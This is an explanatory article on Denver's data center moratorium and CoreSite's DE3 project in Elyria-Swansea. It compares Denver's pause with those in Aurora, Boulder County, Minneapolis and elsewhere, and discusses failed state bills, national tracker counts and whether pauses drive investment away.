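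Denver could also ban new data centers. "We could decide to not build any more data centers at ..." Johnston told Denver7. A ban would end the plans for DE4 and DE5, which may be what residents near the site care about most. Denver's roughly 50 existing data centers would keep running, and DE3 would probably become more valuable because CoreSite would face no new competitors in the city.

A state law could also change Denver's options. It might set minimum standards that the city could exceed, or it might limit what cities can do. Lawmakers failed to agree on data center rules in 2026, and Axios expects another fight at the Capitol in 2027. Council member Diana Romero Campbell said in May that she was grateful Denver was not waiting for the state, according to News From The States.

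The moratorium seems unlikely to end without new rules after a unanimous vote and a public apology. But if the council did nothing, it would expire, and staff would go back to treating data centers like any other industrial use. CoreSite could then apply for a permit for DE4, and the city could approve it without a hearing, as it did with DE3.

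## How does Denver's pause compare with others, and do pauses work?

Denver's one-year pause is typical in length but broad, because it applies to data centers of any size. Several places that paused earlier now have permanent rules, ranging from new zoning standards to near-total bans. Pauses have had much less effect on projects already under way, including DE3. There is little evidence yet on whether pauses push data centers into poorer areas.

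### How many places have paused data centers?

The technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital runs the most quoted count, the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, according to the Miami Herald. The tracker listed 69 active moratoriums in April 2026, most lasting six to 12 months, Deseret News (2026) reported. The Gazette used the same figure in its coverage of Denver's debate. By October 7, nearly 500 communities had passed a pause or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego.

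The tracker counted restrictions in force, while the October figure covers every pause or ban that communities "have passed", so it may include some that have ended. The sevenfold difference therefore doesn't mean the number grew that much in about six months. The tracker also missed many restrictions. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted data center pauses in 34 Michigan communities and at least 24 Georgia ones by April, for a total of at least 58.

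Other totals need similar care. The *Moratorium Nation* (2026) dataset has 222 entries, but some are for solar, wind or battery projects, and 50 of the pauses had already ended. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) used a list of nearly 700 local measures, which includes zoning updates and proposals that hadn't passed. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 places that had "hit pause", but only about 295 had adopted a pause. Most of the others were studying or drafting one. Adhikari's employer, GatherGov, sells developers a service that monitors local meetings, so it has an interest in making the trend look large.

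The number of pauses has still grown. Interconnected Capital's tracker listed eight moratoriums in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* later reported 127 active restrictions on the tracker, up 11 in two weeks. Some of the increase may come from the tracker finding older pauses, but that is unlikely to explain most of it.

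Even 500 would be a small share of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, so developers still have many places to build.

### Is Denver's pause unusually strict?

A first pause most often lasts 12 months, according to Adhikari, so Denver's is typical in length. Its scope is less typical, because Denver froze applications for any project that is mainly a data center, while many other governments stopped only large ones. The table shows how some of these pauses would apply to a new building with DE3's expected draw of about 22 MW.

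| Place | Length | What it stops | Would it stop a new DE3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | One year | Projects that are mainly data centers | Yes |
| Lochbuie, Colorado | Five years | New data centers | Yes |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 18 months | Data centers of 10 MW or more | Yes |
| Minneapolis | Six months | New and expanded data centers, except downtown ones under 350,000 square feet | Yes, unless it was downtown |
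| Montgomery County, Maryland | 18 months | Data centers of 25 MW or more | Probably not |
| New York State | Up to one year | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | No |

The Colorado terms come from *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (Wilson, 2026). Those for Minneapolis come from Daily Planet DC (2026), those for Montgomery County from S&P Global, and those for New York from Brookings. Because of their size limits, pauses aimed at giant AI campuses can easily fail to cover a building like DE3. The full Race Street campus, at up to 75 MW, would be large enough for all six pauses to cover.

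During its pause, Minneapolis let smaller data centers go ahead only downtown. Under the same rule in Denver, CoreSite could have proposed DE3 near its existing downtown site, but not on Race Street in Elyria-Swansea. The pause in Minneapolis was due to end on November 21, and it is unclear whether the council has extended it or adopted new rules.

Seattle's council voted unanimously in June to pause large data centers. Companies had asked the city's electric utility about several, whose combined peak demand would equal about a third of Seattle's average power use, according to *‘This is Seattle’s position on AI’* (2026). Denver faced less immediate pressure, since the two buildings it is known to have stopped weren't due before 2030. Seattle also owns its utility, so it can set terms for power as well as land, whereas Denver has to leave power to Xcel and state regulators.

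Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, has the longest pause in Colorado, at five years. Mayor Jamie Jeffery said it would give all residents "time to let their voices be heard", Wilson reported. A town needs far less than five years to write a zoning rule. Bommarito found that courts most often uphold pauses of six months to a year, so Lochbuie's would be harder to defend if a developer sued.

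Pauses have covered much of Colorado's population. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) listed them in six of the state's 12 most populous counties: Denver, Jefferson, Larimer, Weld, Boulder and Broomfield. That list is now out of date because Weld County changed its zoning code in April to allow data centers under 50 MW on industrial land, and Boulder County replaced its pause in November.

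### What did Aurora's pause stop?

Aurora, Denver's eastern neighbor, rejected a pause three times before passing one. In August its council voted 6–5 against a six-month pause, with the mayor breaking the tie, and chose to write standards without one, Denver7 reported. It rejected a pause again in late October, when residents shouted "shame", according to Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’* (2026). A third attempt failed in early November, although the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*).

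On November 23, Aurora's council finally approved a pause that runs through September 2027. Its main target was a site proposed by Vantage Data Centers. *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (Harford, 2026) reports that Vantage gave up the site because of community concerns about nearby neighborhoods. Around the time of the vote, Mayor Mike Coffman said he was grateful "the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*), which suggests that Vantage had withdrawn before the council acted. Organized opposition probably did more than the pause to end the project, though the repeated votes may have warned the company that a pause was coming.

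Microsoft is going ahead with its data center in Aurora. The city began reviewing the 385,000-square-foot project, more than twice the size of DE3, only hours before the moratorium vote, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). If the council had passed the six-month pause in August, it would still have been in force in November and would probably have blocked the application.

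A city that debates a pause for months gives developers time to file applications before it takes effect. Denver took this risk, because 12 weeks passed between Mayor Mike Johnston's announcement and the council's vote. Some councils avoid it by passing an emergency measure that takes effect at once. California, for example, lets cities adopt an urgent 45-day pause and extend it to about two years while they write rules, according to Adhikari.

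### Why did the state leave the rules to cities?

Colorado lawmakers considered two competing data center bills in 2026 and passed neither. The industry-backed bill, HB26-1030, would have exempted data centers from some sales taxes, with looser requirements for renewable energy. Critics said it would give away revenue for decades without enough environmental protection, according to *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026).

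SB26-102 offered no such tax break. It would have required data centers with a peak demand above 30 MW to seek renewable power, according to Wilson. Construction Owners reported that it also aimed to stop utilities from passing infrastructure costs on to households and would have barred the discounted rates that utilities sometimes offer to attract employers. In disproportionately impacted communities such as Elyria-Swansea, the bill called for public hearings and agreements with residents.

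Both bills died in the last days of the session, after talks on a compromise failed. FAS suggests that a poor understanding of data centers' effects on the environment and communities was one reason. That may have contributed, but the industry also wanted Colorado to match other states' tax breaks, while environmental groups wanted conditions on growth without a subsidy. Booth described "furious competing lobbying campaigns", which suggests that better data alone would not have produced a deal.

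SB26-102 would have given DE3's neighbors limited help, because the building will draw about 22 MW and any requirement that started at 30 MW would not have applied to it. The full campus would have exceeded that threshold.

Cities can do some of what the bill proposed. Denver could require a hearing by no longer allowing data centers by right, and it could encourage agreements with residents by making approval discretionary. But it can't set Xcel's rates or decide which power plants the company builds. Representative Kyle Brown, one of the sponsors, told Wilson that the local pauses show the need for "some kind of floor from the state". He and Senator Cathy Kipp plan another bill in 2027 but haven't decided what it will contain.

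### What happens when a pause ends?

Boulder County is the clearest Colorado example. It began a six-month pause in early June and ended it in November with a unanimous vote to limit data centers to 50 kilowatts, according to *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (VandenEinde, 2026). DE3's computers could use 360 times as much power. The limit allows a small server room but effectively bans commercial data centers. Neighboring Weld County allows projects nearly a thousand times Boulder County's limit on industrial land.

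Aurora, Illinois, had also classed data centers as warehouses. In March 2026, after a 180-day pause, it adopted ordinances specifically for data centers. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned any larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. DE3's size is nearly 14 times Groton's limit.

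Adhikari also cites Social Circle, Georgia, which let its pause lapse once it had passed regulations, and Logan County in northeastern Colorado, which moved to adopt permanent rules so that it could lift its own. Monterey Park, California, went furthest in June 2026, when 88% of voters approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can undo.

Some other pauses have failed. Olive Branch, Mississippi, dropped its pause almost immediately after a developer sued, and Hill County, Texas, did the same when it faced a $100 million lawsuit. Madison County, North Carolina, probably let its pause run out without adopting any data center rules, according to *Known gaps and limitations* (2026), the notes to Bommarito's dataset.

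A pause can lead to permanent rules within six months to a year, but it doesn't guarantee them. As of early September, Adhikari had found 25 places that had extended a pause, five that had repealed one and three that had let one expire. Most of the rest were too recent to judge. It is too early to know whether the new rules have made data centers quieter or cleaner, because few companies will have built anything under them.

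Bommarito advises governments to start drafting the permanent rules by the middle of a pause. Denver reached the halfway point of its pause around November 20, about six weeks after naming its working group, so it is probably behind that schedule. But its ordinance includes exemptions, which 77% of the 348 texts Bommarito studied lack.

A government can also change its rules without a pause. Virginia doesn't allow local moratoriums, so Loudoun County stopped allowing data centers by right and now requires a special approval for each one, Bommarito reported. This closes the kind of gap that let Denver's staff approve DE3 without a hearing. But it takes longer than a pause, and developers can keep applying under the old rules until the new ones pass.

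### Can a pause replace oversight?

Brookings argues that pauses aren't enough on their own. They may calm residents for a while, but they don't slow projects already under construction, as DE3's neighbors have found. Brookings expects the same conflicts to return unless governments use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more, and bring lawmakers, developers and residents together. It also wants lasting requirements for reports or audits, and protection for households' electricity bills.

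Supporters of pauses mostly agree that the permanent rules are what matter. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a pause as time to put stronger protections in place, and the institute recommends at least 180 days so that residents can take part. In Wiscasset, Maine, where officials put a 180-day pause on the November ballot, resident Richard Davis told Tilton that the town would have to spend it "working on language" for new rules. Supporters can also point to Aurora, where Microsoft applied while the city was still working on standards. In a case like that, a pause can support oversight, because a city can apply new rules to a project only if it finishes them in time.

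### Do pauses drive investment away?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Wilson that moratoriums discourage investment and signal that a place is "closed for business". He wants local governments to work with the industry on reasonable rules instead. In Lansing, Michigan, a representative of the pipefitters' union warned that a pause could hurt the city's economy, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

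Diorio's warning is plausible, but the usual evidence for it is weak. FAS cites an estimate that local opposition has blocked or delayed at least $64 billion in projects. That figure includes projects that residents fought in hearings or in court, and it dates from early 2025, when very few places had a pause. In Lansing, the developer Deep Green withdrew its downtown proposal in April, three months before the council voted.

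Denver's pause seems to have cost little so far, since CoreSite wasn't planning to start DE4 or DE5 for years. Some developers may have looked elsewhere without applying, and nobody can count them. If one of them would have built a data center like DE3, each year of delay would cost Denver around $8 million in taxes.

Some Lansing residents worried that developers would go to other cities. Cheyenne, Wyoming, about 100 miles north of Denver, is an obvious destination. In May, its council declined to pass a one-year pause (States Newsroom, *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*, 2026), and the city has chosen to "speed ahead" (Merzbach, *Executive order paves way for Wyoming data centers*, 2026). A large AI campus could go there fairly easily, but a colocation company that wants short cable runs to downtown Denver would be more likely to choose a suburb.

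Denver would lose the tax revenue, but its residents would avoid the noise and diesel exhaust. If the suburb also bought its power from Xcel, Denver residents could still pay part of any cost to the grid.

Pauses also spread, which makes it harder for developers to move elsewhere. Adhikari found that officials or residents had cited another place's pause in 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions studied. A city commission in Englewood, just south of Denver, cited Denver's, as did residents of Clinton, Iowa. Some places act before any data center company shows interest, as Mansfield, Massachusetts, did when it passed a ban, according to Bisnow.

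### Do pauses protect the places that need it most?

The national data compare rural and metropolitan areas, which is only a rough guide to political influence. About 67% of planned data centers are in rural areas, compared with 13% of those operating, according to Pew Research Center's *Most planned data centers in the U.S. are in rural areas*. But only a quarter of the local measures Tilton studied were in rural areas. The two sources define "rural" differently, so the gap between the rural shares of planned data centers and local measures may be smaller than it looks. Pew's data are from February 2026, before most of the pauses, so pauses can't have caused much of the shift toward rural areas.

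In June, about 27% of the opposition groups on Facebook were rural, Tilton reported, which is close to the rural share of measures. This fits the idea that places get protection when residents organize, whether or not they face the most construction. Tilton also notes that rural residents often have little local news and that developers disclose little about their plans, which makes it harder to organize early.

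None of these counts includes the income or race of the people living near a paused site, so they can't be used to tell whether poor industrial districts are faring worse. The two local cases suggest that timing matters a great deal. Aurora residents fought Vantage's project while it was still a proposal, and the company left. In Elyria-Swansea, many neighbors learned about DE3 only after the city had approved it without a hearing, and their campaign won a pause that applies only to later projects.

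While it lasts, Denver's pause protects Elyria-Swansea more than most of the city because the neighborhood has so much industrial land. A wealthy residential district gains little from the pause because its zoning probably wouldn't allow data centers anyway.

If Denver's permanent rules banned data centers near downtown offices and expensive housing but left industrial land open, developers would have even more reason to choose places like Race Street. Minneapolis did the opposite during its pause, steering smaller data centers downtown. Denver could do the same, though downtown land is expensive and residents there would also object to diesel generators.
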